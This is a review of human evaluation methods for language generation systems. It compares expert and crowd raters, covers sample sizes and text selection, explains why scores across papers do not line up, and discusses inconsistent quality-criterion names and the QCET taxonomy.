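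The groups differed in more than expertise. Each teacher read 400 stories and said it took 10 to 20 of them to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers read only one or two. When the researchers showed new crowd workers a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, the workers scored GPT-2 0.79 lower for relevance and 0.44 lower for coherence. This suggests that much of the crowd workers' difficulty came from having nothing to compare a story with, and that the side-by-side design removed a good part of it.

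The teachers also did not agree closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for their coherence scores was 0.14 on the human stories, no higher than the crowd workers reached on their best day. Two of the teachers later met to reconsider the 60 stories they had disagreed about most. They first rescored these without seeing their old marks, and in about a fifth of cases one of them changed their score. After discussion they reached consensus on 80%. The three teachers from Upwork, who repeated the whole exercise, also preferred the human stories and agreed with one another more.

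In translation, Freitag and colleagues compared how crowd workers and professional translators rated entries from WMT 2020 and human translations, using the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation system first, with a score of 5.11, and the two human translations second and seventh. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second, with 4.34 and 4.29, and the crowd workers' top system seventh, with 3.98.

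For English to German, the professionals and the crowd workers both ranked human translations first and second. They disagreed about a third human version, which linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two of them. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The crowd workers' mean scores for the ten entries also covered a narrower range, from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals. Each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ones, which would make the crowd's means noisier but would not narrow their range.

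Knowledge of translation did not guarantee a similar ranking. WMT's own English-German raters were researchers and translators, yet the paraphrased version came last in their official scores. They used a different scale, and fewer than half the segments had a rating after quality checks, so the method may explain part of the difference.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested how much a few minutes of training would help evaluators. They asked Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to guess whether a person or a language model had written a passage. The passages came from stories, local news and recipes, and each worker read five. The 780 workers without training were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was its successor, GPT-3, which is no better than chance. In 150 of the explanations the GPT-3 group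 gave for their guesses, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content.

Another 1,170 workers received one of three kinds of training before judging whether passages were written by GPT-3 or a person. Their accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice passages with explained answers, and 53% after three pairs of human and machine passages. Only the practice passages reliably improved accuracy over no training, and the improvement was not reliable for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Practice had a larger effect on the reasons workers gave for their judgments, doubling the share that concerned content to 50%.

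Guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text is different from rating its quality, and a passage that nobody can identify as a machine's may simply be good. The study had no expert group, so it can't show that teachers or editors would have done better. It does show that a short briefing can't replace experience. This matters because Belz and colleagues found no proper training session in any of the 28 experiments they studied.

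All these experiments used models from 2020 or earlier and checked raters by whether they scored human writing above machine output. That check is becoming less reliable. In *SummEval*, experts already preferred the best system's summaries to the human-written references. A rater in 2026 who scores the machine's text higher may well be correct, so newer comparisons have had to judge raters by their agreement with experts.

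### Comparisons since 2025

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models answered questions about the responses. The 21 questions came from three existing schemes for assessing empathy and a fourth that the researchers introduced. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowd workers were less reliable than the models under all four schemes.

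On the hardest questions, the experts agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67). For the crowd workers the correlation was only 0.17, so they often disagreed with the experts even when the question was clear.

The study's standard has a weakness, however. Several of the questions are about how far a response would make the person with the problem feel understood, accepted or cared for. Three experts can agree on the answer and all be wrong, because only that person knows how the response would make them feel.

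Agreement among crowd workers was also weak in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices. The study recruited 468 workers from Prolific, which many researchers now use instead of Mechanical Turk, and included attention checks. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between OpenAI's model o3 and the workers' average. When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This is weaker evidence than Kumar's because the study had no independent experts and the researchers were judging their own test.

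In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers' median scores for summaries had an alpha of −0.35 with experts' scores for consistency, which is worse than chance. The language model Gemma 3 reached 0.65. On fluency, however, the crowd workers and both language models in the study all had negative agreement with the experts. The workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion. The four criteria come from *SummEval*, which also paired experts with Mechanical Turk workers, so these ratings may well date from 2020. If so, the paper offers a new analysis of older ratings but no evidence about crowd workers in 2026.

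### Crowd workers who use language models

A crowd worker today can also paste the task into a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers in NLP and related fields who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 155 who responded, 44% had seen signs of language models in their data. Of those, 93.2% had expected it, but half had not known what precautions to take.

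The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed at least one suspicious response, not the share of responses. It also covers written answers rather than ratings. It is unknown whether workers use chatbots as often for rating tasks, where the practice would be harder to notice. Respondents most often caught it through a distinctive writing style or an unusually fast reply. Ratings have no writing style, and speed is a weak sign because workers were already rushing through rating tasks before chatbots could help them.

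The consequences would be worst in meta-evaluation. Suppose a team tests a language model as a judge by comparing its scores with those of crowd workers, and a third of the workers took their scores from a similar model. The comparison would then overstate how closely the judge's scores match human judgments.

### Specialists and ordinary readers

Some errors are visible only to a specialist, such as a wrong dose in a hospital letter that any reader could judge for clarity. Crowd workers can also struggle with less technical qualities. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which crowd workers had difficulty assessing whether a text was useful or repetitive, although they could assess other criteria if the researchers interpreted the results with care.

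Mei and colleagues list health care first among fields that demand expertise and still treat human evaluation as the gold standard. They cite a 2025 review by Awasthi and colleagues, *Human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, to support their complaint that evaluations lack standard procedures. The general surveys are a poor guide to how often doctors act as raters, because Belz and colleagues excluded them and Mei's 50% does not distinguish physicians from doctoral students in NLP.

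One argument against using experts as judges is that most texts are not written for them. Van der Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Lentz and De Jong, who found that experts' judgements predicted ordinary readers' reactions only to a limited extent. Experts also have their own opinions about good writing, and they can disagree so much that an automatic metric is sometimes more reliable. Van der Lee and colleagues therefore favour large groups of readers over a few experts. Of the 2018 papers they reviewed, 14 used a few experts and 13 used a larger group of readers.

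Lentz and De Jong also found that experts notice problems that readers miss, so the two groups can complement each other. But that advantage depends on letting experts explain what is wrong. Most of the expert evaluations from 2018 only asked for scores on a fixed scale, which add little to what ordinary readers could provide.

This argument is compatible with the experiments from 2021 because they concern different questions. The teachers and translators were better at finding faults in the text, such as a story that ignored its prompt. None of those experiments tested whether experts can predict what other readers will like or understand. To find out what users will like or understand, a researcher needs judges who resemble them, and crowd workers do so only if the system is for the general public.

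A system's users are not always easy to identify. Bojic and colleagues built a system that answers questions about sleep for the clients of health coaches. A coach decides whether to use, change or ignore each answer before the client receives anything. A sleep specialist could check the facts and a client could say whether the final message helped, but only a coach can judge whether the system makes the coach's work easier. The study of health advice that Reiter describes needed real people, because doctors reading the models' answers to prepared scenarios could not have discovered how badly the models handled confused questions.

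## How many systems, texts, raters and judgements does an evaluation involve?

A few people can produce a very large number of judgements. If every rater scores every output separately, the total is a simple product:

judgements = systems × texts per system × raters per item × quality criteria

Suppose the group comparing summarisers A to D uses 100 news articles instead of 40. With the same three raters and three criteria, it collects 4 × 100 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 judgements. Each rater reads 400 summaries and gives 1,200 scores, which takes almost seven hours at a minute per summary. All 3,600 judgements still come from three people rating summaries of 100 articles.

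Because the numbers of systems, texts, raters and criteria are multiplied together, even a small extension adds many judgements. A fifth system would add 900, and a fourth rater or a fourth criterion would add 1,200. This is probably one reason why human evaluations include so few systems.

The formula uses the number of raters per item, which can be far smaller than the total number of raters. If the group used crowd workers and gave each of them 20 summaries, it would need 60 workers to collect the same 3,600 judgements. Among the papers from 2018 that van der Lee and colleagues reviewed, 83% of those that gave the figures had every rater judge every example, which makes the two numbers the same.

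The total also depends on whether raters score outputs or compare them. If they rank the four summaries of an article side by side, each set of four counts as one item, and the total falls to 100 × 3 × 3 = 900. If they compare the summaries two at a time, each article gives six pairs, and the total rises to 5,400. All three designs use the same systems, articles and raters, so a count of judgements is hard to interpret unless the paper also explains what the raters saw.

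### Figures from published papers

The broadest set of counts comes from the 116 papers from 2018 to 2022 that Belz and colleagues screened.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1–5: 89 papers | 6–7: 14 papers | More than 7: 13 papers | 0 papers |
| Datasets | One: 83 papers | Two: 25 papers | More than two: 8 papers | 0 papers |
| Raters in total | Fewer than 5: 27 papers | 5–20: 19 papers | More than 20: 11 papers | 59 papers |
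| Judgements (estimated) | Fewer than 100: 1 paper | 100–1,000: 34 papers | More than 1,000: 66 papers | 15 papers |

Every paper made clear how many systems it evaluated, presumably because each system has its own row in the results. The number of raters was unclear in half of the papers. The coders could still estimate the number of judgements in most of those papers, because the formula uses the number of raters per item, not the total. About two thirds of the 101 papers with an estimate had more than 1,000 judgements. The true share may be higher, since the survey left out the most expensive evaluations.

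Belz and colleagues obtained further details about 28 experiments from the researchers who ran them. Fewer than four people judged each item in 17 of these experiments, although the total number of raters ranged from 2 to 233. Nine experiments had fewer than 200 items, ten had between 200 and 1,000, and seven had more than 1,000. In seven experiments, each rater judged more than 200 items.

It was often unclear how the work was divided among raters. Thirteen of the experiments used crowd workers. The number of items per worker was known and fixed in five of these, varied in four, and could not be established in the other four. Belz and colleagues also found a paper that reported equal numbers of assessments for all raters, although its files showed very different numbers. If one of three raters makes most of the assessments, the average mostly reflects that person's opinions.

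### Have evaluations grown?

Four surveys give typical numbers of texts and raters. One of them, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), covers 41 papers from the 2019 EMNLP conference. It includes only experiments in which people rated a new system and the best existing one on a fixed scale.

| Survey | Papers from | Texts or items | Raters | No number of texts | No number of raters |
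|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Lee and colleagues | 2018 | Median 100 (2 to 5,400) | Median 4 | Not given | 45% |
| *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* | 2019 | 100 or fewer in 69% of experiments | Most often 3 | 7% | 28% |
| Bojic and colleagues | 2019–2023 | Median 100 | Median 3 | Not given | 17% |
| Mei and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Median 170 (10 to 23,040) | Median 3 | 15% | 23% |

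Mei and colleagues report the most recent figures, a median of 170 texts and three raters. Of the papers that stated the number of raters, 32% used three and 20% used two. Mei and colleagues found no consistent way of choosing or justifying the number of texts. Researchers seem to use three raters and about 100 texts out of habit, copying earlier papers. These numbers are common, but whether they are large enough to detect a real difference is a separate statistical question.

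The apparent rise from 100 to 170 may not be real, because the surveys may have counted different things. Van der Lee and colleagues counted items and gave generated sentences as an example. Mei and colleagues recorded the total sample that people annotated. If a paper compares two systems on 100 articles, one coder might enter 100 and another 200. If the paper doesn't define "item", a coder has to use whichever number it gives.

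The texts also differ in length. Mei and colleagues included only papers on longer generated texts, whereas some raters in 2018 judged single sentences. Reading 170 stories or chatbot conversations takes much longer than reading 100 sentences, so the work per evaluation may have grown even if the number of texts has not.

The drop from four raters to three is even less informative. In the survey of 2018 papers, 14 papers used one to four expert raters and 13 used 10 to 60 ordinary readers. These 27 seem to be all the papers that gave a number, so the median of 4 is the largest number among the small studies. One more large study would have raised the median to at least 7.

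The share of studies with many raters is a better sign of change. Ten or more people took part in 13 of those 27 papers (48%), but in 26 of the 144 papers (18%) for which Bojic and colleagues found the number of raters. Larger groups may have become less common, but the difference could also come from how the two surveys chose their papers.

### Which texts do people judge?

A test set can contain thousands of texts, so researchers often ask people to judge only some of them. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 1,404 papers from recent ACL, EMNLP and COLING conferences and found 270 that did this. Of those 270 papers, 60.7% said the texts were picked at random, and the other 39.3% did not explain how they were picked.

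Bojic and colleagues found almost the same split, with 60% of papers using random selection and 3% describing another method. One paper in the 3%, a dialogue study, removed discussions full of professional language. This made the conversations closer to everyday talk and easier to judge, so the results did not cover how the systems handle professional language.

A random sample can still mislead, because by chance it may contain many similar texts or unusually many that suit one system. Ruan and colleagues also warn that a researcher could draw several random samples and keep the one with the most favourable results. They recommend publishing the list of texts. Others could then check the sample, but they could not tell how many samples the researcher had drawn before it.

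To measure the effect of chance, Ruan and colleagues used 16 existing datasets of human scores for the outputs of 137 systems. This let them compare the systems' ranking on a sample of texts with their ranking on all the texts. When they drew five random samples from each dataset, the ranking changed between samples in 14 of the 16 datasets.

In the main experiment, each random sample contained half of the texts. The system rankings from these samples had an average Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the full rankings, which means that about 84% of the pairs of systems were in the same order in both. The top system in the sample was also top in the full dataset 76% of the time.

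In one of the datasets, people had rated the accuracy of summaries by five systems. One system came next to last in the full ranking, but landed at the opposite end in two of three random samples. Tau was 0.80, 0.00 and 0.20 for the three samples. Each sample had about 220 of the dataset's 439 texts, which is more than most published evaluations use.

Some of these changes are harmless, because a dataset's ranking counts as changed even if only two systems swap places, and two almost equally good systems can swap without misleading anyone. But a claim that one system is the best depends on the order, and a paper's readers see results from only one sample.

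Ruan and colleagues propose a more deliberate way of choosing texts. An automatic metric first estimates how well the systems did on each text. The method sorts the texts by that estimate, divides them into groups and takes one from each group, avoiding texts whose outputs closely resemble those of texts it has already chosen. After people score this batch, a statistical model uses their scores to improve the estimates for the remaining texts, and the process repeats.

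With half of the texts, the new method raised the average tau from 0.68 to 0.83 and identified the top system in 93% of cases. For fluency in *SummEval*, however, tau was lower with the new method (0.33) than the average with random samples (0.42). The method uses automatic metrics to choose which texts people read, so it may work less well on tasks where those metrics are poor.

### One dataset, usually in English

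Better sampling makes the results more representative of the dataset, but not of other kinds of text. Of the 116 papers that Belz and colleagues screened, 83 (72%) used only one dataset. A summariser that outperforms others on news articles may do worse than them on medical reports or meeting transcripts, and an evaluation on one news dataset cannot show this, however many articles the raters read.

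Yang and colleagues extracted more than 11,000 dataset names from NLG papers published between 2020 and 2025, although some may be different names for the same dataset. CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries, was among the most popular, appearing in 303 papers. These figures cover datasets used anywhere in a paper, including for automatic evaluation, so they do not show how many datasets human evaluations used.

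The human scores in two papers that use the same dataset may come from entirely different texts. If two groups each pick 100 articles at random from a test set of 10,000, they will share one article on average.

English was by far the most common system language, appearing in 109 of the 116 papers (94%), followed by Chinese in 11 and German in 9. The numbers add up to more than 116 because some systems, such as translators, handle several languages. English was somewhat less dominant at the specialist conferences that Howcroft and colleagues surveyed, with 82% of papers before 2010 and 75% afterwards.

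In roughly 8,000 papers on NLG, Yang and colleagues found Chinese in 1,142, German in 1,034, Spanish in 537, Arabic in 322 and Indonesian in 145. Translation probably accounts for much of the German total, since one of the most common datasets pairs English with German. These counts cover the languages the systems handled, and people may not have judged texts in all of them.

The language being evaluated affects how many raters researchers can find. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing as a way to reach 100 or more participants, but note that this works mainly for widely spoken languages. Researchers working on a less widely spoken language may have to rely on a few colleagues or students. The typical numbers in the surveys therefore mostly reflect evaluations in English.

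### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Most human evaluations compare five or fewer systems, often including versions of the same one. Van der Lee and colleagues describe a common design in which researchers test several variants of their own system against an established competitor and a simple baseline. A paper with five systems may therefore include only one or two that another group built.

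When each paper evaluates only a few systems, many pairs of systems are never compared directly. Suppose ten papers each evaluate three systems, with no system in more than one paper. Each paper compares three pairs, so together they compare 30. But 30 systems make 435 possible pairs, and no paper compares the other 405.

Readers cannot reliably fill the gaps by comparing scores across papers, because each paper has its own raters, texts and baselines, and no common standard defines what a score of 4 means. Even with the same stories and questions, the mean likability scores from Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers differed by 0.36 points between two days. If these had been scores for two systems in two papers, one system would have looked clearly better.

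Within one experiment, researchers can cancel out differences in how strictly raters score. If one rater scores a full point lower than another, and the stricter rater judges only system C while the other judges only system D, D's scores will be a point too high relative to C's. If both raters judge both systems equally often, the raters' strictness affects both systems' average scores equally, and the comparison is fair.

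*A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020) tested systems that turn an Abstract Meaning Representation, a diagram of a sentence's meaning, into an English sentence. The researchers plotted the range of scores that each rater used and explained that differences between raters did not undermine the comparison, because every rater had judged every system the same number of times. How researchers assign raters to systems and documents also affects how stable a ranking is. Knowles examined this effect for machine translation in a 2021 study cited in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024).

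Raters are not balanced across papers, since those in one paper have usually never seen the outputs in the other. A shared baseline can help a little when comparing systems from different papers. Suppose system D scores 4.2 for fluency in one paper and baseline B scores 3.9, while in another paper system E scores 4.4 and the same baseline scores 4.3. E has the higher score, but D beat the baseline by 0.3 and E by only 0.1.

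Comparing these margins is safer than comparing the scores, but it assumes that the stricter raters mark every system down by the same amount. It also works badly near the top of the scale, because even a perfect system can beat a baseline that scores 4.3 out of 5 by only 0.7. If the two papers used different articles, the baseline may have done better on one set.

Shared tasks avoid most of these problems. Organisers give all entrants the same inputs and evaluate the outputs together, so the same group of raters judges many systems under the same instructions. WMT is the best-known example. Ruan and colleagues reused professional ratings of WMT 2020 translations from seven English–German systems and eight Chinese–English ones, which gives 21 and 28 pairs of systems to compare, whereas a paper with three systems gives three.

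A shared task is only a temporary solution, because systems that appear a year later have no score. The next competition may use new texts and raters, so results from different years are not directly comparable. Some tasks rarely have a competition. When the study of AMR systems appeared in 2020, the only earlier human evaluation to cover several such systems was a shared task from 2017.

That study used a different method from the shared task, and the researchers worried that this might change the results. Before their main experiment, they therefore ran a pilot on the same data and compared the rankings. The order of the systems by fluency was the same in both evaluations. This is reassuring about the ranking but does not make the scores interchangeable. Other groups can repeat the check only if they can obtain the outputs that the earlier raters judged.

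## Which qualities are judged, and do the same words mean the same thing?

Fluency scores from two studies may not be comparable, even if both studies used the same articles and raters, because one may have asked whether the sentences were grammatical and the other whether they read smoothly. Papers usually label each column of scores with a quality criterion, but many omit the question the raters answered.

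### The most common criteria

Researchers ask about fluency more often than any other quality. In the papers from 2018 that van der Lee and colleagues reviewed, fluency appeared 13 times and naturalness 8 times, followed by quality, meaning preservation, relevance and grammaticality with 5 each. Naturalness and quality rank this high partly because a shared task used both. Another 25 criteria appeared only once.

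The pattern is similar in the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined with the help of the original researchers. Fluency was a criterion in 10 of them, coherence in 5 and informativeness in 3, while other criterion names were used 54 times. Fluency accounts for about one in seven uses of a criterion in both surveys (13 of 96 and 10 of 72), so even the most common criterion is a small part of what people judge.

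Yang and colleagues counted criteria in far more papers, published between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to match researchers' names for their criteria to a standard list. The table shows the ten most common standard criteria in human evaluations. The last column gives the share of each criterion's uses covered by its three most common wordings, counting "fluency" and "Fluency" as separate wordings.

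| Standard criterion | Uses | Share with the three most common wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 806 | 93% |
| Relevance to the input | 805 | 62% |
| Factual truth | 778 | 17% |
| Correctness of the output | 694 | 63% |
| Coherence | 630 | 67% |
| Overall quality or preference | 499 | 43% |
| Consistency with the input | 476 | 36% |
| Absence of omissions | 408 | 31% |
| Informativeness | 391 | 73% |
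| Internal consistency | 333 | 52% |

Fluency is evaluated only slightly more often than relevance and factual truth. It stands out in a simple count of names because nearly everyone who evaluates it uses the same word. Factual truth goes by many names, including "factuality" and "factual consistency", and the most common, "factuality", accounts for only 100 of the 778 uses.

The ranking of criteria has changed over time, and differently for each task. In dialogue, fluency and informativeness have dropped sharply, and engagingness and appropriateness are the criteria most typical of the task. In summarisation, fluency and informativeness have also dropped, while researchers ask more often whether the summary is true and whether it leaves anything out. Machine translation has changed less, and fluency and correctness are still among its most common criteria. In question answering, correctness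 dominates. Because criteria are ranked each year against others used for the same task, one can drop in rank without becoming rarer if others grow faster.

Yang and colleagues think fluency and informativeness are judged less often in dialogue than they used to be because modern language models do well on both. A question about grammar doesn't help compare systems if they all write grammatically. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiment, English teachers gave even GPT-2's stories slightly higher marks for grammar than stories written by people, which supports the explanation for fluency.

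The growing interest in factual truth is harder to interpret, because some of it may be interest in consistency with the input. The standard list separates the two, since a summary can match its article and still be false if the article contains a mistake. But the language model was given only the names of criteria, and it put "factual consistency" under factual truth, although in summarisation that phrase often means agreement with the article.

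### One name, several meanings

Howcroft and colleagues tried to find out what raters had judged, regardless of what each paper called it. The 165 papers they coded contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 different names. Coders copied the name, the definition and the question put to raters when the paper gave them. If the definition or question was missing, they used the rest of the paper to write their own description of what the raters seemed to have judged.

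The team then used these definitions and questions, rather than the names, to group evaluations that assessed nearly the same thing, and gave each group a standard name. This produced 71 groups, which suggests that about two thirds of the 204 names were redundant.

The coders found no definition of the criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%) and no record of the question put to raters for 311 (65%). In 98 cases the paper did not name the criterion. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria. Raters may still have received a definition that the paper left out. Belz and colleagues contacted researchers about 28 experiments. Raters received definitions in 17 of them and did not in 3, and the rest were unclear, mixed or did not need definitions.

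Sorting evaluations by what they measured, rather than by the name they used, changes which criteria are most common. Usefulness for a task and grammaticality come first, with 39 evaluations each, followed by overall quality with 35 and understandability with 30. Fluency, one of the most frequent names, falls to joint seventh with 17, because many papers used the word for something else.

| Name in the papers | Number of meanings | Examples of what raters judged |
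|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | Grammaticality; readability; whether a person could have written the text |
| Readability | 10 | Fluency; usefulness for a task; coherence and fluency together |
| Coherence | 8 | The order of the content; appropriateness; fluency and grammaticality together |
| Naturalness | 6 | Clarity; whether a person could have written the text |
| Clarity | 4 | Understandability; whether the content matches the input |

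Some of the 15 meanings of fluency are combinations of qualities, such as fluency with readability. The published list repeats one combination, so the true number may be 14. A common name also has more chances to be given different meanings than a rare one, although clarity was fairly common too and has only four.

A more serious problem is that the coders agreed poorly on the standard names, so the figures 15, 10 and 8 are rough. If two coders read the same vague description of fluency and one chose "readability" while the other chose "grammaticality", the survey would show two meanings where the papers had one.

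The papers' own definitions also show that they use the same word for different qualities. Belz and colleagues collected several of these definitions in their 2020 classification of evaluation methods. One paper used "coherence" for whether a poem has a thematic structure, another for whether a question fits the questions before it, a third for whether a sentence means anything, and a fourth for a conversation's grammar and fluency.

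Papers can also use different names for the same quality. One paper defined fluency as "the extent to which a sentence is in proper, grammatical English", which is almost what another paper meant by grammaticality. Three papers from 2020 evaluated how much of the input's content the output had kept, and called this faithfulness, content similarity and content preservation respectively. A reader who searched for earlier results under one of these names would miss those under the other two.

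### Two fluency scores that cannot be compared

Two of the definitions Belz and colleagues quote come from 2020 papers. Van de Cruys, who built a system that writes poetry, asked raters whether each poem was grammatical and syntactically well formed. Pan and colleagues built a system that writes questions, and their fluency score covered whether a question "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

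The question "Which river did the Eiffel Tower marry in 1889?" would pass the first test and fail the second. To see how this affects results, suppose two groups each build a question generator, X and Y, and raters mark 100 questions from each as fluent or not. X's questions are almost always grammatical, but many make no sense. Y makes more grammatical mistakes, but more of its questions make sense.

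| System | Questions that are grammatical | Questions that are grammatical and logical |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 70 |
| Y | 85 | 80 |

If X's group uses the first definition and Y's group uses the second, X's paper will report 95% fluency and Y's will report 80%. A reader would conclude that X is better by 15 points, although Y is better by 10 points when both are judged by the second definition. This mistake would happen even with perfect raters and identical source texts, because the two groups measured different things.

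The same confusion affects the testing of automatic metrics. BLEU scores match human fluency scores in some studies and not in others, and researchers have often concluded from this that BLEU is unreliable. Belz and colleagues point out that this conclusion assumes all those studies measured the same quality. A metric might track grammar well and logic badly, and would then look inconsistent if some studies used "fluency" to mean grammar and others used it to mean logic. Some of the conflicting results may therefore be compatible, though BLEU has other faults.

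### Questions that ask about several qualities at once

A second problem with Pan and colleagues' definition is that a single score covers both grammar and logic. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 cases in which the question given to raters referred to more than one standard criterion. Most combined two, and a few as many as four. Fluency and grammaticality appeared together in four questions, and readability and understandability in three.

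The 50 cases of combined questions are about 10% of the 478 evaluations. But papers quoted the question for only 167 evaluations, and a combined question is hard to spot when the paper doesn't quote it. If all 50 cases came from those 167 evaluations, the share would be about 30%.

Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that responses vary more when one question combines two qualities, because raters weigh the qualities differently. Suppose raters must answer "How grammatical and readable is this text?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the text has no grammatical errors but its sentences are so long that they have to be read twice. If these were separate questions, a rater might give it 5 for grammar and 2 for readability. With only one answer, a rater who cares more about grammar may choose 4 and one who cares more about readability may choose 2, even though they agree about the text.

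If a single question covers both grammar and readability, averaging over many raters does not show which one is weak. A mean of 3 could come from a system with perfect grammar and unreadable sentences, or from one with simple sentences full of errors. Asking about each quality separately tells researchers which fault to fix, but it requires more judgements.

Some studies still combine several qualities into one criterion. *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, a 2024 study of systems that rewrite sentences in a different style, defines fluency as grammatical correctness, naturalness and overall readability. In its scoring guide, the lowest score is only for sentences that are both ungrammatical and difficult to understand. The guide has no obvious score for a sentence such as "Him like the food very much", which is ungrammatical but clear.

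### A classification of criteria

In 2020, Belz and colleagues proposed comparing criteria by three properties instead of by name: the type of quality, the part of the output that raters assess, and what raters compare the output with.

Evaluation criteria fall into three types: correctness, goodness and features. For a correctness criterion, researchers can state in advance when an output is perfect. For example, a text is perfectly grammatical when it has no grammatical errors. Goodness has no such limit, because even when nothing disturbs a text's flow, a different word might make it more fluent. With a feature, whether more is better depends on the context. Readers may want a funny story but not a funny nursing report. The boundaries between the types also depend somewhat on the setting. The designer of an expressionist poetry generator might prefer less fluent output and so treat fluency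 as a feature.

Raters can assess an output's form, its content, or both. Form is how the text expresses something, including grammar, word choice and style, and content is what it expresses. "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a sentence with good form and nonsensical content.

The third property is the standard of comparison. Raters may need only the output, as when they judge grammar. They may also need the system's input, for example to check whether a summary has left out something important. Or they may need an outside standard, such as a reference work to check facts or a user with a task to complete.

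Three options for each of three properties give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups. The table places six criteria among them.

| Criterion | Type | Part assessed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Correctness | Form | Nothing else |
| Preservation of content | Correctness | Content | Input |
| Factual accuracy | Correctness | Content | Outside source of facts |
| Ease of reading | Goodness | Both | Nothing else |
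| Usefulness for a task | Goodness | Both | User's task |
| Complexity of the text | Feature | Both | Nothing else |

The classification explains why the two fluency scores in the last example differ. Van de Cruys's question is about correctness of form. Belz and colleagues split Pan's into three parts: correctness of form, correctness of content, and correctness of content against an outside standard. A third paper from 2020, by Yu and colleagues, described its criterion only as "judging the question fluency". Belz and colleagues classed it as goodness of form, so the three scores all measure different things.

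Two criteria in the same group can still differ. For example, ease of reading and clarity could both count as goodness of the whole text, judged without reference to anything else. The 27 groups can show that two evaluations assess different things, but showing that they assess the same thing requires a finer list.

### QCET, a standard list of criteria

In 2020, Belz and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the field to adopt standard names for qualities soon, because researchers were used to making up their own. In 2024, Belz, Mille and colleagues observed in *Taxonomy of Quality Criteria for Comparable and Repeatable Evaluation of NLP Systems* that names and definitions still differed widely. They released QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy), an interactive tree of standard criteria.

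For *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) started with the 71 criteria from Howcroft's survey. They added others that seemed to be missing, but only if they could find a paper that had used them, which brought the list to 92. They then read 120 randomly chosen papers from the ACL conferences of 2022 to 2024 and recorded 455 uses of criteria. They found 19 criteria that were not on the list, nearly all from automatic metrics, which brought the total to 111. A shorter account by the same researchers, *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), gives the total as 114.

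The branches of the tree follow the three properties from 2020. QCET also covers automatic metrics, so it adds a branch for comparing an output with target outputs, as BLEU does with reference texts. Each criterion has a definition, an example from a published paper and sample questions for raters. Most also have notes on how to tell them from similar criteria.

To classify a criterion, a researcher asks what makes one system better than another in the evaluation. Belz and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments. In one, eight people booked flights by talking to a system. In the other, 200 people used two search engines to look things up. The experiments had little in common, but both assessed task completion speed, because the better system in each was the one that let people finish sooner.

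The name of a criterion can mislead. For example, in 2018 Novikova and colleagues tested three systems that turn data into sentences and reported scores for "naturalness" on a six-point scale. They did not define the term, but they asked raters, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Belz and colleagues classify this criterion in four steps.

1. **What do raters compare the output with?** The screen also showed the input and another system's output, but the question mentions neither. The criterion therefore belongs with those that concern the output alone.
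2. **Is it correctness, goodness or a feature?** Raters are not looking for errors, and nobody could list in advance everything that would make a sentence perfectly native-like. More is always better, so it isn't a feature. That leaves goodness.
3. **Does it concern form, content or both?** The question does not limit raters to either, and an odd word or an odd idea could each give a non-native speaker away. The criterion therefore covers the output as a whole.
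4. **Which criterion on this branch fits best?** Humanlikeness comes close, but the question is about native speakers in particular. QCET has a more specific entry below it called native speaker likeness, and that is the match.

QCET puts "naturalness" on another branch. There the word means that a sentence is a natural thing to say in a particular situation, which raters can judge only if they know the situation. For example, a native speaker could easily say "Is your bank account overdrawn?", but the question would be unnatural in the middle of a recipe.

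Yang and colleagues used a language model to sort criteria into the QCET taxonomy by name alone, so the model could easily have put a criterion like Novikova's on the wrong branch.

One weakness of QCET is its circular definition of fluency, in which a better system is one that produces more fluent outputs. The definition is circular because QCET avoids words that appear in the names of other criteria. This prevents the confusion of fluency with grammar but gives raters no guidance on what fluency is. The notes are more helpful. In them, fluent text flows well and never makes the reader stop abruptly, while readable text has common words and short, simple sentences. A series of very short sentences with the same structure would therefore be readable but not fluent.

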